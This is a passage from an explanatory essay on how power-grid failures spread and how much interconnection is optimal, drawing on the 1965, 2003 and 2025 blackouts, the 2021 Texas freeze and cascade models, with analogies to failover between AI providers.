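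The missing capacity equalled nearly half of ERCOT's record winter peak. In the 50-unit example, that corresponds to about 20 units out at once, which independent failures would produce about once in ten trillion trials. The cold was a common cause of the failures. Across Texas and the neighbouring states, freezing equipment accounted for 44 per cent of the outages, reductions in output and failed starts. Fuel problems accounted for another 31 per cent, mostly because the cold had cut the supply of natural gas. The cold also raised demand for heating, which widened the shortage. The failures cascaded to some extent too, because some of the load shedding cut power to gas facilities that supplied power stations.

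The experience of neighbouring operators suggests that stronger links would have helped ERCOT, which could import at most 1,220 megawatts. Cohn explains in *Connecting Past and Future* (2022) that Texas utilities decided separately about links across the state line, and that some dropped theirs after 1935 to avoid federal regulation. The neighbours, SPP and the southern part of MISO, belong to the large eastern grid. Together they had about as much load as ERCOT and lost about as much generation, with losses averaging 20,000 megawatts in SPP and 14,500 in southern MISO over slightly different days. Yet their separate peaks in load shedding add up to only 3,418 megawatts. MISO was drawing nearly 13,000 megawatts from places further east that had escaped the arctic weather, and passing some of it on to SPP.

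The comparison is imperfect because ERCOT's load exceeded its forecast by much more and ERCOT had somewhat less generating capacity installed, but it is still strong evidence that links to an unaffected region reduce the harm from a common cause. But those links have limits. The heavy flows strained MISO's own lines, so MISO cut SPP's imports, and SPP then had to shed up to 2,718 megawatts of load. A bigger line from Texas to SPP alone would also have connected Texas to a neighbour that was short of power itself.

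A storm in December 2022 disabled even more capacity than the freeze did, 90,500 megawatts across several regions, according to *A multi-stage probabilistic framework to estimate gas-fired generator performance* (Mahmud and Dubey, 2026). The paper analyses records of gas-fired units in New York State from 2013 to 2022. In the most severe combination of cold and demand, the chance that a new weather-related failure would begin in any given hour reached 24 per cent. The records don't identify individual plants, so they can't show how closely any two plants fail together, but they do show that failures cluster in the hours when the grid most needs the capacity.

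### What an AI operator would need

A company that runs an AI deployment could get the same gain from failover, but only if it met similar conditions.

For an AI deployment, an account with a second provider is a reserve only if that provider has idle computing capacity when the first one fails and will give it to a newcomer ahead of its regular customers. The grid operator MISO put its own system first, and an AI provider may likewise favor its regular customers unless a contract requires otherwise.

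To use shared reserve capacity, a deployment would need working network connections, valid credentials, permission to send the data there and a usage limit high enough for the full load. If one gateway program handles all the switching, it is a single point of failure like the single transformer, and its own failures set a minimum risk of shortage that adding reserves cannot remove.

Sharing reserves among AI deployments would require an acceptable substitute model, which is harder to find than replacement power. An insurer that switches to another model for summarizing claims has to know beforehand that the new summaries will be accurate enough and that its other software can read them.

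Finally, it would need the two services to fail independently. Two providers that rent the same data centre may both go down at once. Separate data centres don't protect against wrong answers, because different companies' models tend to make some of the same mistakes.

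## How a failure spreads through a power grid

When a large generator stops, replacement power flows over lines that are already carrying other power, even if this exceeds their capacity. This flow lets linked systems support each other, but it also lets a failure in one system overload the next.

A failure can spread by overloading lines, by throwing generators out of step, or by pushing frequency or voltage beyond what equipment can tolerate. Most large blackouts involve more than one of these.

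### Overloaded lines

Suppose three lines, A, B and C, run from a region with cheap generation to a city and together carry 1,100 megawatts. If B has twice A's impedance and C has three times A's, then A carries 600 megawatts, B carries 300 and C carries 200, because flow is inversely proportional to impedance.

| Line | Relative impedance | Limit (MW) | Flow with all lines working (MW) | Flow without A (MW) | Flow without A and B (MW) |
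|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 700 | 600 | – | – |
| B | 2 | 500 | 300 | 660 | – |
| C | 3 | 700 | 200 | 440 | 1,100 |

Line A sags into a tree and trips, meaning its relay disconnects it. Its 600 megawatts move at once to B and C, which now divide the whole flow in the ratio 3 to 2. B carries 160 megawatts more than its limit, while C has 260 to spare. Together the two lines could carry 1,200 megawatts, more than the city is importing, but nothing steers the excess to C. B overheats and trips. That leaves C with all 1,100 megawatts, far above its limit, so it trips too.

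To keep B in service after the loss of A, operators would have to reduce the city's imports to 833 megawatts, when B would carry exactly 500. They could start generators in the city or shed 267 megawatts of load. If the overload is modest, they have some minutes to act, because a line takes time to heat up and sag. Under the N-1 criterion, operators would have limited imports to 833 megawatts from the start, less than half of the three lines' combined limit of 1,900.

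When a line fails on a real grid, its flow spreads over many other lines. The next line to overload may be far away and belong to another company.

### Relays that disconnect healthy equipment

A relay's setting is based on the danger to one line or one generator, not on the load the rest of the grid will have to carry once that equipment disconnects.

Some relays also disconnect lines that are not in danger. A common type, the distance relay, divides voltage by current to estimate the impedance between itself and a fault. A short circuit produces low voltage and high current, so the ratio drops sharply. Heavy load on a weakened grid can do the same. Suppose a relay trips its line when the ratio falls below half its normal value. If voltage sinks to 80 per cent of normal and current rises to 170 per cent, the ratio is 47 per cent of normal and the line trips even though there is no short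 circuit.

Backup relays are especially prone to tripping under heavy load when there is no fault. Engineers install them to cover faults further along the grid in case the nearest relay or circuit breaker doesn't work. A distant fault has a weaker effect on local measurements, so a backup relay needs a more sensitive setting, which heavy load can trigger more easily.

If every relay were slower or less sensitive, fewer disturbances would spread, but more equipment would burn out. A tripped line can return to service within minutes or hours, while a wrecked transformer or turbine may take months to replace.

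### Generators out of step

The lines between generators act somewhat like springs. A power station sends power down a line by running slightly ahead of the generators at the far end, by an angle that engineers call δ. The power that flows is

P = (V₁ × V₂ ÷ X) × sin δ

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends and X is the line's reactance, which makes up most of its impedance. The flow is greatest when δ reaches 90 degrees. Beyond that, running further ahead reduces it.

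Suppose a station produces 800 megawatts and two identical lines connect it to the grid, each able to transfer at most 700 megawatts by this formula. With both lines in service, the station runs about 35 degrees ahead. If one line trips, no more than 700 megawatts can leave. The turbine still delivers 800, and the surplus speeds up the generator until the angle passes 90 degrees and the station falls out of step with the rest of the grid. Engineers call this loss of synchronism. It takes seconds, and it can happen even if the remaining line is far from overheating.

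Large currents then surge back and forth, and relays separate the machines before the currents damage them. If whole regions lose step with each other, the grid can break into islands, parts that are cut off from one another but still running. Each island has its own frequency, which depends on whether it has too much generation or too little.

### Frequency

When an island is short of generation, its frequency falls at a rate that depends on its inertia, the energy stored in its spinning machinery. *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025* (Rouco, 2026) puts Spain's stored energy just before the blackout at about 57,000 megawatt-seconds. The initial rate of fall is the missing power times the normal frequency, divided by twice the stored energy. If Spain had been running alone at 50 hertz and had lost 2,000 megawatts, its frequency would have started to fall by about 0.9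 hertz per second. The continental grid has far more spinning machinery, so the same loss lowers its frequency much more slowly, and connected regions have a steadier frequency as long as the links hold.

Falling frequency can reduce generation further. Steam stations use electric pumps to supply water to their boilers, and these pumps slow down as the frequency falls. The boilers then get less water, so the stations' output drops when the grid is already short of power.

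When an island has too much generation, its generators speed up, and steam stations disconnect to protect their turbine blades. If too many disconnect, the island is left with too little generation.

### Voltage can collapse or climb

Voltage depends on the local balance of reactive power. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it, such as motors, lowers the voltage. A transmission line's capacitance produces a nearly constant amount, while its inductance absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current.

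A line might produce 60 megavars of reactive power and absorb 100 at full current, a net loss of 40. At half that current it would absorb only 25, leaving a surplus of 35. A line therefore lowers voltage when it is heavily loaded and raises it when lightly loaded.

Most voltage failures have been collapses, in which heavily loaded lines absorb more reactive power than nearby generators can supply and the voltage falls. Many appliances then draw more current to get the same power, so the lines absorb even more reactive power. Shedding load breaks this loop. Rouco gives an example from 17 December 2001, when parts of Spain ran short of reactive power and the system avoided a collapse by shedding load.

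The opposite failure starts with lightly loaded lines and high voltage. If relays disconnect power stations that have been absorbing reactive power, voltage rises at the remaining stations, and their relays may disconnect them too, even if every line is well below its limit. In *The Iberian Blackout*, Albustami and Taha (2025) call this an overvoltage cascade and contrast it with the cascades usually studied, in which overloads spread from line to line.

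### November 1965

The Federal Power Commission (1965), the American electricity regulator of the time, traced the Northeast blackout of 9 November to one relay that tripped at the Sir Adam Beck No. 2 hydroelectric plant, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. Five lines ran north from Beck towards Toronto. In 1963 Ontario's power company changed the lines' backup relays to cover more kinds of fault, and set that relay to operate at about 375 megawatts. This was well below what the lines could carry, but far above what they carried at the time.

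By November 1965, breakdowns at a new steam station had forced Ontario to import more power, and winter demand was rising. Average flow on one of the five lines had reached 356 megawatts. At 5:16 p.m. an ordinary fluctuation raised it to 375, and the relay disconnected the line, which had no fault. The company's operators didn't know about the relay's setting.

The other four lines took on the extra flow and tripped within about two and a half seconds. About 1,500 megawatts that had been serving the Toronto area reversed direction and flowed into New York State. The Niagara generators sped up and fell out of step with the rest of the grid, and the main lines across the state opened about a second after the last Beck line tripped. Within four seconds of the first relay operating, the region had split into four islands, except for Maine and part of New Hampshire, which kept their supply.

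The island around Niagara had far too much generation. Its steam stations disconnected as the frequency rose. Then the machinery that positioned the water gates at Beck used up its oil pressure responding to the swings in load, so those generators shut down too, and the area became short of power.

In New York City, Consolidated Edison had about 1,100 megawatts of spare capacity on 47 running steam units. This exceeded the 600 to 800 megawatts of demand that the break-up added at first, but steam units can't raise their output quickly. One unit held about 350 megawatts of the reserve and added only 80 in the first four or five minutes. The demand from outside the city grew, frequency kept falling, and by 5:28 the system had shut down.

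The city's system operator had the authority to shed load or cut the lines that were draining power. Under industry guidelines, operators were to stay connected if at all possible, and no instruction gave a frequency at which to disconnect. The operator tried to cut the main link, but too late to help. In the Commission's view, shedding load in time might have prevented a city-wide blackout.

About 30 million people lost power across 80,000 square miles. The Commission thought that well-integrated pools made supply more reliable, and that these systems did not yet form such a pool. It did not conclude that the companies should have stayed separate.

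### August 2003

At 15:05 on 14 August 2003, the grid around Cleveland and Akron was operating within its limits. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force calculated that the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures, including the loss of the Harding–Chamberlin line. The Task Force therefore ruled out the hot day's heavy power flows, low voltages and unavailable generators as direct causes of the blackout.

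At 14:14, FirstEnergy, the utility that ran this part of the grid, had lost the control-room software that raised an alarm when equipment changed state. Its operators didn't realise this and went on treating the absence of alarms as a sign that nothing was wrong.

Harding–Chamberlin, a 345,000-volt line, touched a tree and tripped just after 15:05. Hanna–Juniper did the same at 15:32 and Star–South Canton at 15:41. None was carrying more than its rated limit. FirstEnergy had let the trees grow too tall, which the Task Force calls the common cause of all three failures. The failures were also linked, because the loss of each line put more current on the remaining lines, which heated them and made them sag. Trimming the trees would have protected the lines at those loads, and promptly reducing the flow probably would have too.

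Neighbouring companies telephoned FirstEnergy about signs of trouble, but its operators saw nothing on their own screens to match. The grid operator MISO, which was responsible for monitoring the region's reliability, was using outdated data for key lines and failed to notice that FirstEnergy's grid could no longer survive the next loss. Shedding load around Cleveland would have relieved the lines, but FirstEnergy had no effective plan for doing that by hand, and its operators didn't know they needed one.

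The diverted power moved onto 138,000-volt lines, which have much less capacity, and from 15:39 these failed one after another. At 16:05:57 a backup distance relay tripped the Sammis–Star line, although the line had not touched a tree and there was no short circuit. The relay measured the ratio of voltage to current, which had fallen into its tripping range because voltage was low and current was high.

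Sammis–Star had been the last 345,000-volt route into northern Ohio from the east. Until it failed, the failures were confined to one corner of the state. Afterwards, power for Cleveland had to come through western Ohio and Michigan, and lines there began to trip within about three minutes. Michigan's grid began to break apart at 16:10:36. Ohio had separated from Pennsylvania before 16:10:39, and power surged around Lake Erie through New York and Ontario. By 16:10:45, the Northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid.

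The lines in Ohio had taken an hour to fail, through overheating and contact with trees, and operators could have intervened during that time. Relays and loss of synchronism then drove the final break-up, which took about nine seconds and left operators no time to intervene.

The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts of load. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost to the country range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

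### April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 spread through rising voltage. No earlier blackout in Europe had happened this way, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators.

Bialek (2026) reports in *Iberian blackout* that wind and solar plants were producing about 70 per cent of Spain's power at midday, mostly in the south-west. Only ten conventional stations, fewer than usual, were continuously adjusting their reactive power to control voltage, and few of them were in the south. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so stations in the north could do little to control voltage in Andalusia.

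Portugal required its wind and solar plants to help control voltage. Spain's plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to the power they produced, whatever the voltage. When a plant's output fell, it absorbed less reactive power and voltage rose.

Two episodes of oscillation came first. From 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage swung about 0.6 times a second, which Bialek attributes to faulty controls at a solar plant. From 12:19 to 12:22, generators in Iberia swung against those at the eastern end of the continental grid, roughly once every five seconds. By Rouco's measurements, the power exchange with France varied over a range of 1,480 megawatts during the second episode.

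Operators followed an agreed procedure to damp the oscillations, reconnecting lines to make the network stiffer and reducing exports to France. These steps also left more lines in service with less current in each, so the lines produced more reactive power. Voltage had dipped at times during the oscillations, and operators had switched off some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. Those reactors were therefore not in service to limit the voltage when it began to climb.

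Voltage began rising faster at 12:32. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's report, describes the sequence of events. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. If their power factor was 0.98, as in an example by Albustami and Taha, they absorbed about 100 megavars less reactive power as a result. Smaller wind and solar plants reduced output or disconnected, some for unknown reasons. High voltage tripped rooftop solar panels, so houses drew more power from the grid.

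At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped on high voltage and disconnected plants producing 355 megawatts. They had also been absorbing 165 megavars. Voltage rose again, and the remaining disconnections came much faster:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
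| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

The grid went from the steep rise in voltage to total blackout in about 90 seconds. Bialek puts the loss at more than 30 gigawatts and the number of people affected at 55 million.

Portugal had no voltage problem of its own, and no generator there disconnected until 12:33:18, but its link to Spain caused it to black out too. France lost power only in a small area near the border, because relays cut the lines to Spain. But during the recovery, Spain used power from France and Morocco to restart parts of its grid. Portugal needed up to 12 hours to restore supply and Spain up to 16.

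### Why cutting load could not stop the rise in voltage

As generators disconnected, frequency on the Iberian grid fell, and automatic load shedding began in Spain and Portugal. Shedding load helps when frequency is falling, but it also raises voltage that is already high.

Bialek gives two reasons why disconnecting customers raised the voltage. The customers' motors had been absorbing reactive power, which helped hold the voltage down. Disconnecting them also reduced the current in the lines, and a line absorbs less reactive power when it carries less current. In the earlier example, halving the current changed a line from absorbing 40 megavars to producing 35. The higher voltage then disconnected more generators, frequency fell again, and the scheme shed more load.

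Many local circuits now contain solar panels, so cutting off such a circuit removes generation as well as demand. Depending on the hour, this can make the shortage worse.

The grid needed equipment that could absorb reactive power within seconds. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to decide which of the remaining reactors to use and connect them by hand. According to Albustami and Taha, the panel judged manual control too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only automatic equipment could have limited the voltage. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

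More inertia would not have prevented the blackout, though some commentators had blamed the small number of heavy spinning generators in a system full of solar panels. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, cites the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe even with much higher inertia. Inertia slows changes in frequency, but the generators were disconnecting because of voltage. Conventional stations could still have helped by controlling voltage, if enough of them had been running in the right places and had responded properly.

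### Triggers and the conditions for spread

The triggers of these blackouts were small. In 1965 a healthy line tripped at a setting that rising winter demand would probably have reached soon anyway. The Ohio grid could withstand the loss of the first line that failed. The Granada trip removed 355 megawatts, while Rouco notes that Spanish rules require the system to withstand the loss of 3,000 after a short circuit. The three main groups of disconnections before the collapse totaled only about 2,000 megawatts.

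The triggers had large effects because many components had the same weakness. All five lines from Beck had backup relays that tripped them far below their capacity, so the loss of one line was enough to trip the rest. Three of FirstEnergy's lines ran over trees that nobody had trimmed. When the output of Spain's renewable plants fell together, so did their absorption of reactive power, and many of the plants had relays set to trip at similar voltages. Spreading a load over several components gives little protection if they all fail at nearly the same stress.

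In Spain the companies involved disagree about which weakness mattered most. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, blames the power companies in *The SO presents its report* (2025). It found that the plants whose loss started the blackout had disconnected while voltage was still within the legal range, and that conventional stations had not absorbed the reactive power the rules required.

Rouco blames the operator for scheduling too few conventional power stations in the south and centre. He and his colleagues calculated how much renewable generation in the south could disconnect before voltage became uncontrollable. For one substation, they calculated a limit of 1,268 megawatts on the day, and 2,758 if the operator had used the schedule it adopted two days later. Undoing the changes made to lines and reactors between 12:00 and 12:30 would have raised the limit to 2,964. But the operator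 made many of those changes to damp oscillations, which might also have caused problems. Endesa and Iberdrola, two of the country's largest generating companies, commissioned the study and supplied its data.

ENTSO-E's panel supports parts of both accounts. It found that some plants' relays tripped below the required voltage, and that several conventional stations gave less support than they should have. It also faulted the rules, which let Spain's 400,000-volt network run at up to 435,000 volts, while Portugal's limit was 420,000. Some Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435,000 volts, which left no margin above the network's operating limit. The panel's mixed verdict deserves more weight than either side's because it had no commercial stake in the answer and included both regulators and operators from many countries. In April 2026 Spain's competition regulator opened cases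 against both the grid operator and power companies.

Better monitoring would have helped in each blackout, but in different ways. Ontario's operators could see the flow on their lines but did not know the relay setting that made it dangerous. FirstEnergy's operators needed a working alarm, or at least a way to notice that it had failed. Spain's operators could see the voltage on the transmission network, which at Granada was 417,900 volts just before the first trip, within the limit. But the relays that tripped often measured voltage elsewhere, behind a transformer or inside a plant's own network.

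Albustami and Taha propose a check that predicts the voltage at each relay after a possible disturbance. In simulations, including one that reproduced the Iberian mechanism on a 2,000-node network, it flagged every event that led to a further trip within the time the relays took to operate. But if an operator doesn't know a plant's relay settings well enough, the check cannot show that the plant is safe. Operators had especially poor data on small solar installations, which they could neither monitor nor control.

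The time available for human decisions also differed. Consolidated Edison's operator had about 12 minutes and no clear instruction. FirstEnergy's operators had an hour but were unaware of the danger. Once the first Spanish plants tripped, nobody could have done much by hand in the 22 seconds before Iberia began to lose synchronism. The decisions that could have changed the outcome there came earlier, when officials set the rules for voltage control and operators planned which stations would run. UKERC reports that the grid operator had already identified the need for renewable plants to control voltage and was waiting for the regulator to approve the change.

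## How much interconnection is best

Links between grids bring in both help and disturbances. We can't tell from the blackouts of 1965, 2003 and 2025 whether the affected grids had too many links or too few, because nobody can rerun those blackouts on a different network. Researchers use models instead, but they get different answers, mostly because they make different assumptions about what a link does.

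### When each failure causes others

In a branching process, each failure directly causes some number of further failures, and each of those causes more in the same way. The average number that one failure causes directly is λ (lambda). Starting from a single failure, the expected total is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − λ)

provided λ is below 1. If λ is 0.5, the expected total is 2, the original failure and one more. If λ is 0.9, it is 10. At 1 the sum has no limit. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, call this the critical point. Above it, a cascade may continue until nothing is left to fail.

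As λ rises, the risk of a very large cascade grows much faster than the average cascade size. Suppose each failure directly causes λ others on average, and the number it causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events. The chance that one failure leads to a total of at least 100 is then about 1 in 60 billion when λ is 0.5 and 1.7 per cent when λ is 0.9. Even at 0.9, about 41 per cent of failures cause no others, so a grid could go through many harmless failures before a large cascade.

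In *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) measured λ from 14 years of records from one large North American utility. They grouped outages less than an hour apart into one cascade, and started a new generation within a cascade whenever more than a minute passed between outages. The 10,942 automatic line outages formed 6,687 cascades, of which 84 per cent ended with the first generation. Overall λ was 0.28, so there were about 1.4 outages in total for every initial outage.

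λ was 0.55 in cascades that involved bad weather and 0.13 in the rest. Part of that difference probably arises because a storm can bring down several lines within an hour without one outage causing another, and the method can't separate those outages from knock-on failures.

λ most likely changes with the state of the grid, since a constant λ of 0.28 is so far below 1 that blackouts like the one in 2003 would seem almost impossible. Failures affect each other more strongly when lines are heavily loaded, so an average over 14 mostly ordinary years is a poor guide to a grid that has just lost three of its main lines.

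### The sizes of blackouts

Large blackouts are rare, but much less rare than most familiar statistical distributions would predict. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, studied reports from 1984 to 2006 and found that the number of blackouts above a given size in the western grid was roughly inversely proportional to that size. This is a power law, a type of heavy-tailed distribution. At the recorded rates, 200 years would bring 441 blackouts above 500 megawatts, 243 above 1,000 and 18 above 10,000.

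That works out to one blackout above 10,000 megawatts every 11 years. If the number of blackouts kept falling exponentially with size at the rate seen between 500 and 1,000 megawatts, there would be one that large in nearly 40,000 years.

Carreras and colleagues also compared the risk from large and medium blackouts, defining risk as probability times cost. Blackouts above 1,000 megawatts carry about 12 times the risk of those between 100 and 1,000 if cost grows as the 1.5th power of the load lost, and a little under three times if cost is proportional to the load lost. These ratios are rough, because the western records contain only 111 blackouts above 100 megawatts and a few of the largest dominate the result. The power law fitted the eastern grid's data on lost load poorly.

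Blackout sizes follow a power law, which a branching process produces at its critical point. Dobson and colleagues argue in their 2007 paper that grids drift towards that point, which could explain the pattern. While blackouts are few, companies save money by loading their lines more heavily. After a large blackout they reinforce the grid, which lowers the stress again.

In *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020) offer the simpler explanation that city sizes follow a power law too. When a grid splits, an island that is short of power has to cut load roughly in proportion to its population, and the largest city on the island accounts for most of the cut. In their simulations of the German grid at moderate loading, nearly 98 per cent of blackouts involved only one split. In artificial networks, the heavy tail in blackout sizes disappeared when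 they replaced realistic city sizes with evenly distributed ones.

Both explanations are plausible, and the blackout records are not enough to choose between them. So the fact that a cascade model produces a power law is weak evidence for the model.

### The sandpile model

Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, calculated how many links to a neighbouring network would best protect a network from large cascades. They used a sandpile model, in which grains of sand stand for load. Each grain lands on a randomly chosen node. When a node holds as many grains as it has links, it topples and sends one grain along each link, which may make the nodes it is linked to topple. A small share of the grains disappears on the way, so sand doesn't build up for ever. The next grain lands only after all toppling has stopped.

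A node with three links is equally likely to hold zero, one or two grains, so an arriving grain makes it topple one time in three. When it topples, it sends out three grains, and if its neighbours also have three links, those grains cause one further toppling on average. λ is therefore almost exactly 1, which puts an isolated sandpile at the critical point.

The main experiment used two random networks of 2,000 nodes. Every node had three links inside its own network and, with probability p, one link to the other network. Each toppling then causes, on average, 1 − p/4 topplings in the same network and p/4 in the other. When p is 0.075, these averages are 0.981 and 0.019. If no load returned from the other network, an average cascade would involve about 53 topplings in the network where it started, whereas at λ = 1 the average has no limit. Some load does return, but most cascades are small,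 so the other network usually absorbs the load it receives.

Raising p from 0.0005 to 0.075, or from about one link between the networks to about 150, cut one network's chance of a cascade of more than 1,000 topplings by 70 per cent. Adding still more links raised the chance again, for two reasons. The neighbour's cascades can enter through more links, and a node with an extra link can hold an extra grain, so the two networks store more sand and a large cascade has more load to spread. Something similar can happen on real grids, where new tie lines often come with new demand and heavier transfers.

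An owner who cared only about large cascades in their own network would therefore choose a p of about 0.075. But adding links up to that level also made the largest cascades across both networks bigger. To find out why, Brummitt and colleagues kept total capacity constant by having each new link between the networks replace one inside a network. The largest joint cascades then hardly grew, so most of the earlier growth had come from the extra stored load. That growth was modest, at about one extra toppling for each extra link.

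Owners may also disagree about the best number of links between their networks. When nodes had three internal links in one network and four in the other, the lower-capacity network did best with p at about 0.05 and the other with p at about 0.3. An owner who mainly wanted to avoid small cascades would choose no links between the networks, because small cascades became more common as p rose.

The study also covered two real grids in the southeastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and eight lines between them. The largest cascades in the 504-node grid became smaller as the number of connecting lines increased from zero to eight and then to sixteen. This agrees with the first part of the result, but sixteen lines are too few to test for an optimum. Both the 70 per cent fall and the later rise come from the random networks.

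Weron and Simonsen (2005), in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, had already questioned the sandpile as a model of blackouts, partly because the times between North American blackouts didn't follow the exponential pattern that earlier work had reported. Carreras and colleagues replied that random triggers at a slowly changing rate would explain those times, and that the timing of triggers is separate from how failures spread. Their reply is convincing, but it removes an objection without adding evidence for the model. Brummitt and colleagues themselves point out that sand doesn't obey the laws of electric circuits. They defend the model partly by citing the power laws in blackout data, but city sizes might explain those power laws equally well.

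### Sharing load and needing each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) covers a different kind of link, in which two networks depend on each other. For example, a power station needs computers to control it, and the computers need electricity. In the paper's model, every node in one network has a partner in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network. Removing some nodes disables their partners, which cuts further nodes off from the main body. Those nodes' partners then fail too, and the process repeats.

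A single random network whose nodes have four links on average keeps a main connected body until 75 per cent of its nodes have gone, and that body shrinks gradually to nothing as the losses approach that point. Two mutually dependent networks with the same average collapse after losing only about 39 per cent. The share of nodes still working then drops abruptly from 31 per cent to practically zero, so an operator who watched the number of working nodes would get little warning.

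The two models lead to different recommendations because their links work differently. In the sandpile model, a node that loses its link to the other network keeps working but loses an outlet for its load. In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, a link only adds a way for a node to fail, so the best number of links is necessarily zero. That result is a reason to avoid needless dependence, but it has no bearing on whether two companies should share reserves.

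A link can also change from one kind to the other, as the line between the mill town and the seaside town did when the towns gave up generating plant to save money. The same can happen when failover lets two AI providers share load. If each gives up its spare capacity because it counts on the other, both come to depend on the link.

### Models with power flow

Engineers object that models like the sandpile ignore how power shifts to parallel routes, sometimes hundreds of miles away. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much this matters on 40 areas of the eastern grid. They removed nodes and compared how many generators the remaining nodes could still reach on the map with how much load a power-flow simulation lost. The two measures followed similar trends when averaged over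 many runs, but in individual runs their correlation was only 0.48, and for random failures it was 0.21. Some removals that cut less than 10 per cent of the connections to generators caused very large blackouts.

Hines and colleagues tested measures of connection rather than the sandpile model, but the model has the same weakness because its load moves only between neighbours.

Scala, De Sanctis Lucentini and colleagues (2015), in *Cascades in interdependent flow networks*, go to the opposite extreme and assume that a failed line's flow divides equally among all the surviving lines, however distant. This makes collapse abrupt. If the lines' limits are spread evenly between 0 and 100 megawatts, 40 per cent of the lines fail at an average load of 24 megawatts per line, and all of them fail at 26 megawatts.

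They then let two such networks pass part of their excess load to each other. Stronger coupling widened the range of loads at which both networks survived and the range at which both failed, and narrowed the range at which only one failed. If the two networks were identical and equally loaded, coupling did not change the load at which they broke down, because neither had spare capacity to take on the other's excess.

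Modelling power flow realistically can reverse the conclusion for links between a power grid and its communications. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) joined a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid to a communication network and disabled 5 per cent of the nodes at random. In two of the three versions of their model, the grid served more of its load as coupling increased, because the control centre could detect overloaded lines and quickly reduce generation or demand. This held even when local power cuts could disable communication equipment. Coupling did harm only in the third version, where generators and loads stopped as soon as their communication node failed.

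The sandpile model had an optimum at an intermediate level of interconnection, but none of the versions in this study did. This doesn't refute the idea that grids can have too many tie lines, because tie lines carry power and communication links carry instructions. The study does strengthen the case for designing equipment that keeps running when it loses communication.

*Does size matter?* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2014) comes closer to the question electric companies faced. It compares one large grid with several separate 100-node grids, for example one 1,600-node grid with sixteen small ones. In the simulation, demand grew over time and operators reinforced lines after blackouts. The large grid had fewer blackouts because it had more sources of power and more routes to each customer. Blackouts cut off about the same share of load on average in both arrangements, but the large grid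 had a heavy tail of very big blackouts.

They assumed that bigger blackouts also last longer, so they took the cost of a blackout to be proportional to the square of the load lost. The best size was the one at which the large grid's risk was lowest compared with that of the separate grids. This size depended strongly on how likely an overloaded line was to fail.

| Chance that an overloaded line fails | Best grid size (nodes) |
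|---|---|
| 7.5% | 230 |
| 3.7% | 332 |
| 2.8% | 449 |
| 1.8% | 656 |
| 0.9% | 1,895 |

A grid can be larger than the best size and still be safer than separate small ones. At a failure chance of 7.5 per cent, the small grids became the better choice only when the larger grid reached about 500 nodes. The last figure in the table is an extrapolation, because the largest simulated grid had 1,600 nodes. Larger grids would presumably do better if the cost rose less steeply with size. The figures also don't translate into a territory or a number of megawatts, because engineers can represent the same real grid with many nodes or few. The useful result is the trend that more reliable equipment justifies a larger grid.

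The amount of power on a link also matters. Titz, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems*, simulated about 1.1 billion double line failures in the European grid for each of several levels of carbon emissions. When a small exporting region separated from the grid, the blackout usually stayed inside that region. At very low emissions, however, the sudden loss of imports could bring down the rest of the grid, because transfers were larger and there was less spinning machinery to slow the change in frequency. As one remedy, they examined strengthening selected lines and reserving the added capacity for emergencies instead of trade. A company could therefore gain more safety from an extra line by leaving much of it unused, but it would give up some of the savings that usually pay for the line.

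These flow-based studies use a linear approximation that ignores voltage changes. None of them could have reproduced the overvoltage cascade of April 2025, so they probably miss some of the ways a link can spread a failure.

### Texas

Only direct-current ties join the Texas grid to its neighbours. *SPARC* (2026), a study of cascades in European infrastructure, explains that such ties act as a barrier because they transfer power without passing on the frequency disturbances through which a cascade spreads. A break-up like the one in August 2003 therefore can't pull Texas generators out of step. The ties also keep disturbances in Texas from spreading to neighbouring grids.

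It is hard to say how much this protection has helped Texas. The 2003 blackout didn't reach the neighbouring states, so Texas would probably have kept its power even if its grid had been synchronised with theirs.

The disadvantage of isolation is easier to see. In the freeze of February 2021, the most that Texas could import was about 6 per cent of the load it was cutting at the worst point, while MISO drew over ten times as much from its neighbours as Texas could. Isolation didn't protect Texas, because the cold did not spread through connections between grids.

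Texas could get more help without giving up the barrier if it built larger direct-current ties, preferably to regions with different weather. The ties would cost money, and Texas would come to depend on them if it then kept less generating capacity of its own.

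## AI services that depend on the same computing facilities

Rival AI services can fail together even if they exchange no traffic or data, because a fault in something they both rely on can stop both. Similarly, power plants on both sides of the Texas border failed together in the freeze.

### The layers behind one request

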